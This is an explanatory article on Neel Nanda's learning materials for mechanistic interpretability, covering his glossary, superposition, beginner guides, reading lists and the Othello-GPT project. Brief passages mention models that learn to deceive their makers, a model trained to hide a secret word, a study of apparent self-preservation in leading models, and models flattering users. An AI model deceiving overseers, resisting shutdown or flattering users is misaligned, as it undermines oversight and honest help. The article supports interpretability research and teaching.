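# Neel Nanda's educational writing for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability

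## The field in 2022 and the glossary that explains it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internals of neural networks to work out how they function. Training leaves a network with billions of numbers that let it write code or finish a story, but nobody designed the procedure those numbers encode. Since 2022, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has produced a large body of teaching material for people who want to enter the field.

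After Cambridge and several research internships, Nanda joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah on reverse engineering transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. By the time Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he had left to do independent research, was producing resources for newcomers, and was about to start a job at DeepMind. He told Filan that he does the work partly because it is fun and partly for safety, because once programs reach human-level intelligence, it may be hard to tell one that has the goals its makers intended from one that has learned to deceive them.

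A newcomer in 2022 met a small literature with a lot of jargon, scattered across papers that Nanda thought well written but that nobody had designed as introductions. He wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) to pay off some of this "research debt", the explaining that researchers put off while they publish. It belongs to a longer series:

- October 2022: an annotated list of his favourite papers, with a second version in mid-2024.
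- Late 2022 onwards: videos in which he walks through papers or records himself doing research.
- December 2022: the glossary, and a first getting-started guide, "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability".
- September 2025: a longer guide, "How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher".

### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In between, it passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with every input. The weights are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. An activation is normally a vector, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. A small language model might have 768 dimensions, far too many to take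 in at once, so researchers have to find parts that make sense separately.

Nanda's candidates for those parts are features. A feature is a property of the input or of some piece of it, such as a text being Python code, a token ending the phrase "Eiffel Tower", or an image patch containing a curve. He admits that the idea is fuzzy and conveys it mostly by example, but he requires that the model actually represent the property. For example, whether a text has an odd or even number of vowels is not a feature of a model that never computes it.

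A circuit is the part of a model that computes some features from earlier ones. One of the glossary's examples begins "John and Mary went to the shops" and continues "then John gave a bottle of milk to". A competent model predicts "Mary". The circuit that researchers traced for this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has roughly three steps: some components detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that information to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. A circuit accounts for one behaviour relative to some alternative. This one explains why "Mary" gets a higher score than "John" but, as Nanda points out, not why the model predicts a name at all rather than a word like "the".

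A component can be active during a task without influencing the answer, so researchers intervene. They run the network up to a chosen activation, edit or replace it, and let the run continue. The crudest edit sets a neuron to zero. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from a different run. Suppose a researcher runs a second sentence in which Mary hands over the milk, making the right answer "John", and copies a single activation from that run into the original one. If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that activation carried information about who was giving and who was receiving. If the prediction doesn't change, the researcher tries another component.

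### Superposition, with a worked example

Nanda's preferred hypothesis, which he finds the most natural, is that a model stores each feature as a direction in activation space. A network mostly adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, so it can easily compute how far an activation extends along a given direction. The size of this projection gives the strength of the feature. Researchers rely on the same idea when they train a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to read a concept from activations.

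Each feature can be read without interference from the others if their directions are at right angles, but an n-dimensional space has room for only n such directions. Nanda gives the example of a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and 768 dimensions in its residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. There are almost certainly more features than dimensions. Superposition is when a model represents more than n features in an n-dimensional activation space.

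A made-up example shows its drawback. Three features, A, B and C, lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The projection of any one of them onto another is cos 120°, or −0.5. The network passes each reading through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
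|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference, so the network represents three features in two dimensions without loss. When two are equally active, each reads at half its true strength, and when all three are equally active, they cancel out. Interference also makes the network harder to study. A and B at strength 1 with C absent produce the same activation as A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1, so a researcher can't tell from the activation alone which features produced it.

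Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active about 2.9% of the time and two or more about 0.03% of the time. Drawing on toy-model experiments at Anthropic, Nanda describes superposition as lossy compression that suits features that are rare and not very important. He calls it "extremely unclear" whether the tidy geometry of such toy models carries over to real ones.

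Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the compression. They are second networks trained to break activations into many parts that are rarely active and, with luck, interpretable.

Nanda's glossary draws two distinctions that are easy to skip but matter later. The first is between superposition in places like the residual stream, where the model only stores features, and superposition among neurons, where it computes with them. (A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP, the block in each transformer layer that applies a non-linear function to every entry separately.) The second is between superposition and polysemanticity, which is when one neuron responds to several things, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets. Having more features than neurons guarantees polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if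 two features in a two-neuron layer each lie at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes, both neurons are polysemantic, but the features are at right angles and a rotation separates them perfectly. People still confused the two ideas, and a couple of such conversations prompted a LessWrong post titled *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

### What kind of document it is

The glossary is a very long outline of nested bullet points on the note-taking site Dynalist, with a plain web copy that Nanda calls "janky". The section on mechanistic interpretability comes first, runs to several thousand words, and includes a refresher on linear algebra. A section on the basics of machine learning follows, which Nanda included because he thinks nobody can reverse engineer a system without understanding its parts in detail.

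Nanda meant the glossary to be used in two ways. A reader stuck on a term in a paper can look it up, and a complete beginner can read from the top for an overview of the field, following links when an entry doesn't explain enough. He tells beginners to skim the tangents when bored and move on when confused. This is sound advice, since one tangent, which he labels "massive", is a derivation of why networks work in logarithms of probabilities.

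Besides defining each term, Nanda tries to convey why the concept matters and where people get confused, and he marks his own opinions. The entry on universality, the hypothesis that the same circuits appear in different models, also covers a stronger version in which a finite family of circuits reflects deep principles of learning. He calls this version "IMO probably false". He also tells the reader when he has invented a term, and after one explanation he says he is unhappy with it and refers people to the original paper. A beginner can therefore usually tell settled vocabulary from one researcher's guesses in late 2022, and it is mostly the guesses that have become outdated.

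### The definition of the field has widened

In 2022 Nanda defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms", and compared it to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary. In the 2025 guide, the term covers any understanding of a network that comes from studying its internals. For example, a probe that uses a model's activations to detect harmful requests clearly fits the newer definition but barely fits the older one, because it doesn't recover an algorithm.

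The glossary already covered the wider idea under the name "white-box interpretability", which Nanda defined as any technique that looks at activations and weights to see what they mean. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability was arguably a sub-field of it. The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since spread to more or less the whole category. This shift accompanied Nanda's turn away from full reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) announced that turn for the DeepMind team as a whole.

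### Are neurons legible after all?

In the glossary, Nanda judged the hypothesis that each neuron corresponds to one feature to be mostly true of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that early researchers studied neuron by neuron, but "at best only slightly true for transformers". Much of the field shared this doubt, and it was a large part of the reason researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

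In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on the InceptionV1 research, disputed the doubt about transformers in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He first challenged the historical evidence. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the dog neurons stored the feature for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Another famous piece of evidence was a neuron that fired for both cats and cars. It responds to a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor*'s 2026 summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

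He also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after he used later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. I think this experiment bears most directly on superposition, because a network with too few neurons should start combining unrelated concepts in the same neuron. The small versions didn't do this, and their neurons represented broader concepts instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car.

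Cammarata reports an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, as "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

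The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on every pass, the model's prediction error (loss) rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for most of their causal effect. The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. A judge model that saw only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a removed neuron with a simulation based on its description recovered 73% of the restorable damage, though only where the neuron fired strongly. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely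 polysemantic.

Support also came from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the last of the four Gospels. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

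The replies to Goodfire mainly question the scope of its results. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so even a small share of a large model leaves many neurons to interpret. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objected that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used, and asked for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers would most want an explanation to hold on those inputs. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Media Monitor*, estimated that people currently understand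 less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

The glossary's remark about neurons in transformers now looks too pessimistic, at least for strong activations. Nanda's standard for calling a neuron monosemantic was always loose. He would probably apply the word to a neuron that activates strongly for one feature and weakly for many others, and a good share of Goodfire's neurons would meet that standard. Goodfire's results don't affect the definition of superposition or the argument from 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, because that argument concerns storage in the residual stream and Goodfire measured MLP neurons.

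Nanda found Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported his reason in *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026): approximating what each neuron does is not the same as understanding how the whole network works. In the terms he taught in 2022, a list of features is not yet a circuit. The objection applies more strongly to the 90% figure than to the work of Tigges and colleagues, who traced how upstream neurons drive each neuron they studied and how downstream neurons use its output.

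## What beginners are told to read, code and practise

Nanda published his first getting-started guide in the same month as the glossary. The first three of its four steps involve writing code, and only the last, reading the glossary, is optional. He thinks beginners should spend at least a third of their time coding and playing with the insides of models. A simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, rather than the hours or days usual in machine learning, so beginners who write code find out quickly what they have misunderstood.

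### The 2022 guide

Each step comes with a test, and learners who can already pass it may skip the step:

1. Learn the basics of machine learning. The learner writes and trains a small network that recognises the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset.
2. Understand transformers. The learner writes a working GPT-2 in a template notebook, without copying and pasting, and automatic tests check the code.
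3. Learn the tools. The learner works through Callum McDougall's tutorials for TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for reading and editing the activations of GPT-style models, and should understand 80% of the solutions.
4. Read the glossary and follow the gist of most of it. For 80% of its sections, the learner should have a rough idea of the topic and why it might matter.

Nanda deliberately made the MNIST test easy because he wants people to learn just enough machine learning to be able to learn more. The GPT-2 exercise is the hardest to fake because its tests fail if the code is wrong, whereas only the learner can judge whether 80% of the solutions made sense.

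When a reader asked how long the steps take, Nanda guessed 10–40 hours for the first, 10–20 each for the second and third, and 5–20 for the glossary, for a total of 35–100 hours. He was "extremely uncertain" about these numbers and kept them out of the guide because someone who needs 60 hours for a supposedly 20-hour step might feel bad.

For the first step, he recommends the Barebones Guide, a list of prerequisites he wrote with Jess Smith. Nanda and Smith think people wildly overestimate the skills needed. They ask for linear algebra (above all, what a basis is and why a matrix is a map between vector spaces), basic probability and calculus, some Python, and enough PyTorch, the standard machine learning library, to run a linear regression on a GPU. In an earlier version, they sent readers with these skills to a list of papers, but they now send them to the 2022 guide.

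After the four steps, Nanda offers three ways to continue. The default is to build on a paper. The learner loads the model studied in the paper and checks the paper's claims while reading, looking for the ones that seem most suspicious and for places where the technique could break. The learner then replicates the main results and moves on to original work, such as checking whether they hold in another model. The second way is to read around the field. Nanda still wants people to understand a few papers deeply, write code as they read, and produce something at the end, such as a talk or a notebook that replicates a key claim.

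The third way, and the least gentle, is to work on an open problem. Nanda supplied plenty in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts on topics from tiny language models to game-playing agents. One problem is to reverse engineer a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. He rated the problems by difficulty:

| Rating | Nanda's rough guess |
|---|---|
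| A | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation |
| B | Several weeks at least, but still approachable for beginners |
| C | Could fill a two- to three-month internship |
| D | Ambitious, and so far only a rough idea |

Nanda tells beginners to stick to problems rated A or B and to pick one that looks too easy, because newcomers are very bad at judging difficulty. They can also try their five favourites for a day or two each and keep the best. Jay Bailey put all the problems into a sortable table, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, partly to help people find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the series saying that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems, because it was out of date and didn't discuss sparse autoencoders.

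*Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which Nanda wrote for a hackathon, is a version of the course for people with one weekend. It tells participants to watch his one-hour video on transformers, skim the TransformerLens demo, pick a problem and look things up when stuck. The project with the least coding is to read the texts that most activate a neuron, guess what it detects, and type in new text to test the guess. Nanda thinks small models trained on a task like addition are most likely to give a satisfying answer in that time, because the researcher knows exactly what the model was trained to do.

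### The 2025 guide

In the 2025 guide's schedule, a learner spends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then moves to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of a sprint, the default is to drop the project unless it is going really well. By a month Nanda means about 200 working hours, so someone with ten hours a week has about 20 weeks. Those 200 hours are twice the top of his 2022 estimate, although they now cover more.

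Four techniques are essential, and the learner should be able to code each of them on GPT-2 Small:

- activation patching;
- linear probes;
- using a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained;
- finding the texts in a dataset that most activate some part of the model.

Two more techniques, steering vectors and direct logit attribution, are nice to have. Steering vectors are directions that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Direct logit attribution measures how much one component directly raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. Learners may look things up and get help with the code, as long as they can explain the core of each technique correctly.

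Most of the practice comes from ARENA, a large set of coding tutorials by McDougall. Nanda selects parts of it because few people could finish it all in a month. The essential parts cover the basic interpretability tools and how to build a transformer. He also recommends the chapter on activation patching, and calls the one on sparse autoencoders worthwhile if the reader doesn't get stuck on how to train them.

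For the short projects, he gives specific suggestions so that beginners don't have to think of a good idea themselves:

- Replicate the finding that one direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then try it on a new model. Trying it on a new concept is harder, because the learner needs new data.
- Rebuild the probes from *Geometry of Truth*, a paper on detecting whether a model represents a statement as true, on a more modern model, and try to break them.
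- Take a model that someone has trained to keep a secret word, and find the word by as many methods as possible.
- Use the website Neuronpedia to form a hypothesis about how a small Gemma model reaches an answer, then test it by changing the prompt.

The first two start from a known result and the last two from something puzzling. Nanda wants people to do some of each, because open-ended exploration is usually less familiar.

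### What changed between the guides

| | 2022 guide | 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| When to move on | After passing each test | After a month, finished or not |
| Starting knowledge | Very little | Basic Python and introductory machine learning |
| Software | TransformerLens | TransformerLens, or nnsight for larger models |
| Techniques | No fixed list | Four essential, two optional |
| First research | A paper, an open problem or wide reading | Several short projects |
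| Language models | A suggestion for help with plotting | Tutor, search engine and critic |

Nanda kept the emphasis on linear algebra, the exercise of writing GPT-2 from scratch, and the advice to extend an existing paper. He dropped the MNIST test and no longer presents wide reading as a separate path. He now warns that academic types often spend months reading papers before they write any code. He says learners should still read at least one paper carefully from start to finish, but put very little effort into most others.

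He also added methods that don't look inside the model. The right first step is often to talk to the model and watch what it does. He supervised a project on apparent self-preservation in leading models that started this way and never needed more complex methods.

The biggest improvement is probably the time limit. A perfectionist can always decide they haven't quite understood 80% of something, but a deadline makes them move on. Some people will therefore start projects with gaps in their knowledge, which Nanda accepts because they will learn which gaps matter by working on a project.

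### Making a model happier

One exercise in the 2025 guide combines several of these skills. The learner asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. Subtracting the averages gives a steering vector:

v = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

While the model replies to new prompts, the learner adds αv to each activation at that layer, where α sets the strength of the steering. Another language model then rates how happy the replies sound. If the vector works, the ratings should be higher with steering than without it.

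In a made-up example with two dimensions, suppose the happy prompts average (3, 5) and the sad ones (1, 5), so v is (2, 0). The second number, which might reflect that all the prompts are short English sentences, cancels out. With α = 2, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (5, 4). But only what the two sets share cancels, so if most of the happy prompts are about weddings, v will partly represent weddings as well as happiness.

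The first of Nanda's two warnings is to leave out the first token of every prompt, because its activation is often unusually large and behaves oddly. Suppose this activation has length 3,000 and is the same for every prompt, and the learner averages over all the tokens in a prompt. If the happy prompts have 10 tokens each and the sad ones 12, the first token adds 300 to one average and 250 to the other. The steering vector then has a component of length 50 that reflects only the difference in prompt length.

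The second warning is to try many values of α, since the model's behaviour depends heavily on it. A small value may do nothing, and a very large one can outweigh everything else in the activation and turn the output into nonsense. Reading the replies as well as the ratings helps, because a model that just repeats "happy" could score quite well.

### The reading lists

In October 2022 Nanda published his first reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. He sorted the papers into four levels of priority and, for many of them, told readers which parts to study and which to skip. In mid-2024 he replaced the list with a v2, which groups papers by topic and puts the most important in bold. He suggests reading all his summaries first, then choosing a few papers to study in depth. He thinks reading the summaries may be about as good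 as skimming the papers.

In his notes on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for example, an Anthropic paper he worked on, Nanda tells readers to engage deeply with the residual stream, with how attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) work, and with induction heads. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Neel Nanda" appeared earlier and the current token is "Neel", the head looks back at what followed "Neel" last time and predicts "Nanda". He suggests skimming or skipping the parts on eigenvalues and tensor products, which he says have "the worst effort per unit insight" in the paper. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, he recommends the strategic picture and the first two sections. He thinks the rest is very cool but doesn't obviously apply to real models.

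The 2024 list has new sections on sparse autoencoders and activation patching. The early work on image models, including one paper that was a top priority in 2022, has mostly gone. A paper on induction heads fell from the second level to a "Bonus" section, as did Nanda's own work on grokking, from the third level. Grokking is when a small network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts getting new ones right. Nanda says nothing important has properly built on either paper.

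His treatment of ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, changed even more. In 2022 the paper was a strong contender for his favourite by anyone other than Chris Olah, mostly because of how it located facts. The method could make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. By 2024 Nanda used the paper as a puzzle about how good-looking results mislead people, and put his answer in a simple cipher so that readers could look for the flaw first. The method added a new fact that overrode the old one without having to delete it, so a mention of the Eiffel Tower could make the model say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. The puzzle is one of the best items on the list for beginners because it gives them practice at doubting a famous paper.

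Readers also doubted some of the list. Buck Shlegeris objected that *A Mathematical Framework* wrongly treats one-layer transformers as equivalent to tables of simple three-token patterns, and that many people believe a stronger claim about induction heads than the evidence supports. Nanda replied that he recommends the paper for its way of thinking about the parts of a transformer. He thinks this survives the criticism even if the paper somewhat overclaims. Shlegeris agreed that the idealised algorithm is healthy to think through, but said it "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing". Nanda added a caveat to the list. For a beginner, the "Neel Nanda" example is therefore best read as something attention can do, rather than as a full description of any real head.

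Nanda had also called his grokking paper the most rigorous piece of reverse engineering, and perhaps the only truly rigorous one. Jason Gross named three other works he considered comparable, including his own on mathematical proofs of how well a model performs. Nanda said this was fair, changed the wording to "one of the most" and linked to the comment, although he hadn't studied the other papers closely enough to recommend them. He had also said that nothing important had built on the grokking paper, and another reader asked whether *The Clock and the Pizza*, one of Gross's three, counted. Nanda thought it was nice but below his bar for "important", which he said fewer than half the papers on his own list would probably meet.

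Nanda spent five to ten hours writing the list. About a year and a half later he said that it "direly needs an update", but that even a year of use had made it worth writing. The 2025 guide still recommends it and gives its date, alongside a newer review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Nanda, one of the review's many authors, warns beginners not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers each wrote their own sections.

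### Paper walkthroughs

Nanda recorded himself reading some of the harder papers aloud and commenting on them. The first of these videos, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, is a three-hour monologue he did in one take with no preparation. He says which parts are underrated, which are a waste of time and which he expects to replicate. He liked the format because it was much less work than writing a paper and he could do it in the evening when he was low on energy.

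One viewer, a master's student with a maths background, had tried the paper before with little success and felt they understood it pretty well after the video. Hearing which parts of the maths they could ignore helped most. Another viewer called the video fantastic but planned to rewatch at least parts of it. They wanted clearer diagrams and more examples of induction heads, which they had found the hardest part.

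Nanda's advice on when to watch the walkthroughs isn't consistent. In the 2022 guide he recommends watching them before digging too deep into the papers, but by 2024 he had heard that this one works best after reading. The right order probably depends on the paper. *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which Nanda made with Charles Frye, covers only part of the paper and is aimed at people who haven't read it, though he expected them to get more out of the video if they already understood transformers. Someone who can't follow a paper loses little by starting with the video.

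### Learning with language models

By 2025 Nanda thought that anyone entering the field without using language models regularly was missing out. His main worry is that models tend to flatter users by praising explanations they present as their own, so he suggests saying that someone else wrote them. A learner might say that a friend wants brutally honest feedback and will be offended by anything less. In one exercise, the learner gives a model a survey of the field in its context window (the text it can process), explains each core technique, asks for feedback in this way, and revises until the explanation is right.

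This trick replaces one bias with another, because a model primed to find mistakes may report some that aren't there. Learners can check for this by submitting an explanation they know is correct and seeing what mistakes the model reports.

He also recommends giving the model the paper, or the source code of the software, so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. To catch invented claims, a learner can ask for supporting quotations and check them, or show the answer to a second model. Nanda thinks a point that two models make independently is probably not a hallucination. Checking the quotations is safer, since different models learn from much of the same text and can share a misconception.

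Nanda's advice on coding with AI depends on the goal. In a tutorial, he says learners should use a model only as a tutor in the browser and never copy its code, much as in the 2022 exercise. It can also generate new exercises, with blank functions to fill in and tests to check them. In research, he wants people to use AI coding tools heavily. But if a model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing, in case it has a bug.

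Nanda expected this part of the guide to go out of date quickly, and its list of models is now out of date. In September 2025 he recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking. By December 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. His default family of open models to study was Qwen3, which also has successors. One is the Qwen3.6 model that Tigges and colleagues used for their work on neurons, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, a type he tells beginners to avoid because it needs more or larger GPUs.

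## How the materials teach research

Someone who has finished the tutorials can run an experiment but often doesn't know which one to run. Nanda wrote about this part of the job in a sequence of four posts in April and May 2025, after supervising more than 20 papers, and condensed much of it into the 2025 guide. The first post, *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), splits a project into four phases:

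| Phase | Aim | What the researcher does | How beginners go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem | Extends a paper or takes an idea from a mentor | They hold out for the perfect project |
| Exploration | Gain information | Plots data, varies the inputs, follows surprises | They think they should already have a plan |
| Understanding | Find out whether a hypothesis is true | Designs experiments that could prove it wrong | They treat feeling convinced as evidence |
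| Distillation | Reduce the findings to a few well-supported claims | Tightens the evidence and writes it up | They leave the writing to the last minute |

In practice, researchers move back and forth between phases. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are in the understanding phase when they are still exploring. They feel bad about having no hypothesis or obvious next step, although he often spends more than half a project working out what is going on. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said that this kind of undirected poking around had led to his biggest insights.

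### One project from start to finish

Nanda's work on Othello-GPT best illustrates how the materials teach research. He got the main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days, then published them with an account of his decisions.

Othello is a board game in which one move can flip the colour of several of the opponent's pieces. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small transformer on random games until it could predict legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, but they could still read the state of the board from its activations. Strangely, linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, while non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, reduced this to 1.7%.

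Nanda borrowed nearly all of the ideation phase of *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The puzzle came from a paper by Li, who had also released the model, data and code. Nanda expected models to store features as directions, which a linear probe can read, but Li's model seemed not to. If it didn't, much of Nanda's understanding of how networks work was in doubt.

Nanda knew nothing about Othello, so he began by playing it for 30 to 60 minutes. He then measured how much each layer affected the predicted moves, but got stuck on activation patching because he couldn't think of a principled way to make two games with similar boards but different moves. Instead, he took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last, which made a particular square illegal to play. He compared the two runs and found about ten neurons that seemed to matter. Patching one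 of them recovered 75% of the difference in that square's score. He looked at the 30 positions, out of 3,000, where this neuron was most active. In some, one square was black and its diagonal neighbour white, and in others the colours were reversed, depending on whose turn it was.

This gave him a hypothesis. Perhaps the model doesn't store whether a piece is black or white, but whether it belongs to the player about to move. With +1 for that player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, the model would store:

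| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black piece | +1 | −1 |
| White piece | −1 | +1 |

Over a whole game, black pieces have a value of +1 along this direction on half the turns and −1 on the other half, so a linear probe trained on every turn can't use it to identify colour. In positions with black to move, +1 always means black. Nanda trained probes on one player's turns at a time, and they were almost perfectly accurate. He suspects that the non-linear probes had combined the piece's owner with whose turn it was, which a linear probe can't do.

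A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Nanda tested this by reversing a square's value along the probe's direction. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. He calls this intervention the weakest part of the work because it took some fiddling with settings and he only looked at individual cases.

The write-up took much longer than the experiments. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later published the finding in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*; Wattenberg had also worked on the original study. The paper didn't settle how the model works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), a project from Nanda's stream of the MATS mentoring programme, found evidence for many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board, but couldn't rule out that the model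 also uses a single neat algorithm.

Nanda says he got pretty lucky and has no idea whether beginners should try to work this fast. He had enough experience to guess which checks he could skip. Beginners can copy his choice of problem more easily than his speed. Wong (2025), for example, replicated the Othello work on a six-by-six board, then spent 16 hours over two days on an extension and found several new linear features.

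### Watching the process

Nanda wishes more researchers would show how they work, and since 2022 he has recorded himself doing research. In the first video, *Real-Time Research Recording* (Nanda, 2022), he tests whether a small transformer can determine the order of its tokens without positional information. He trains it to predict the previous token, and a two-layer model succeeds.

Viewers watch Nanda turn the question into an experiment and spend 15 minutes debugging sudden spikes in the loss. One viewer, commenting on *Real-Time Research Recording*, was pretty sure the cause was a "max" that should have been a "min" in the formula for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Using min would raise the rate to its intended value over the first 100 steps and keep it there, whereas max(1, step/100) makes it ten times too high by step 1,000.

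A paper would normally leave out the spikes and list its results so that each experiment looked like the obvious next one. A recording shows how often the researcher is guessing and how fast the work moves. Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick enough. A group of five watched the first video together and kept pausing it to predict what would come next. This is probably the best way to use the recordings, because viewers have to make each decision themselves before they see Nanda's.

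### Learning the fast skills first

Nanda orders research skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they got something right:

- Minutes to hours: writing, running and debugging experiments, and interpreting a single result.
- Days: understanding the concepts, exploring without getting stuck, and writing up results.
- Weeks: choosing the next experiment, deciding when to change direction, and recognising bad ideas.
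- Months: coming up with good ideas.

Nanda tells beginners to practise the quick skills first and borrow ideas from papers or a mentor, because feedback on ideas comes slowly. A learner who runs one experiment every half hour sees 400 results in a month of 200 hours. If it takes three months to find out whether a project was a good idea, they find out only four times a year. The division between quick and slow skills is approximate, because some quick tasks involve slow skills. Running an experiment may take minutes, but learning to notice that its result doesn't support the conclusion can take far longer.

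For the first short projects, the 2025 guide has some rules with numbers in them:

- After two hours without learning anything, try another approach. After two or three dead ends, it's fine to pick another problem.
- When stuck, set a timer for five minutes and list things to try. Do the same before testing a hypothesis, but list ways it could be false.
- Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, stop and look for a faster way to get the information.
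- After each project, spend at least an hour on a post-mortem: what worked, what didn't, and what to do differently.

The limits are looser in full projects, where Nanda suggests trying a new approach after five hours without learning anything and seriously considering a change of direction after two days. Having some limit matters more than the exact numbers, because beginners are bad at telling slow progress from a dead end. But someone who drops every problem at the first difficulty never learns how to get unstuck.

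### Doubting a result

Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process: Key Mindsets*, estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a boring explanation that its authors didn't test. That guide and *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) describe several ways to avoid this mistake.

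Suppose a learner makes the happiness steering vector from the earlier exercise, and the average rating of the model's replies rises from 4 to 7 out of 10. Nanda's tests would look something like this:

- Alternative explanations: the replies may just repeat the word "happy".
- Baselines: if a cheerful sentence in the prompt raises the rating to 8, the vector works but there is little reason to use it. The learner should put as much effort into the prompt as into the vector.
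- Ablations: the learner removes or replaces one part of the method at a time. If a random vector of the same length also gives a 7, the "happy" direction wasn't responsible.
- Random examples: the write-up includes replies that the learner picked at random, as well as the best ones.
- Claims fixed in advance: the learner records which predictions came before the results.

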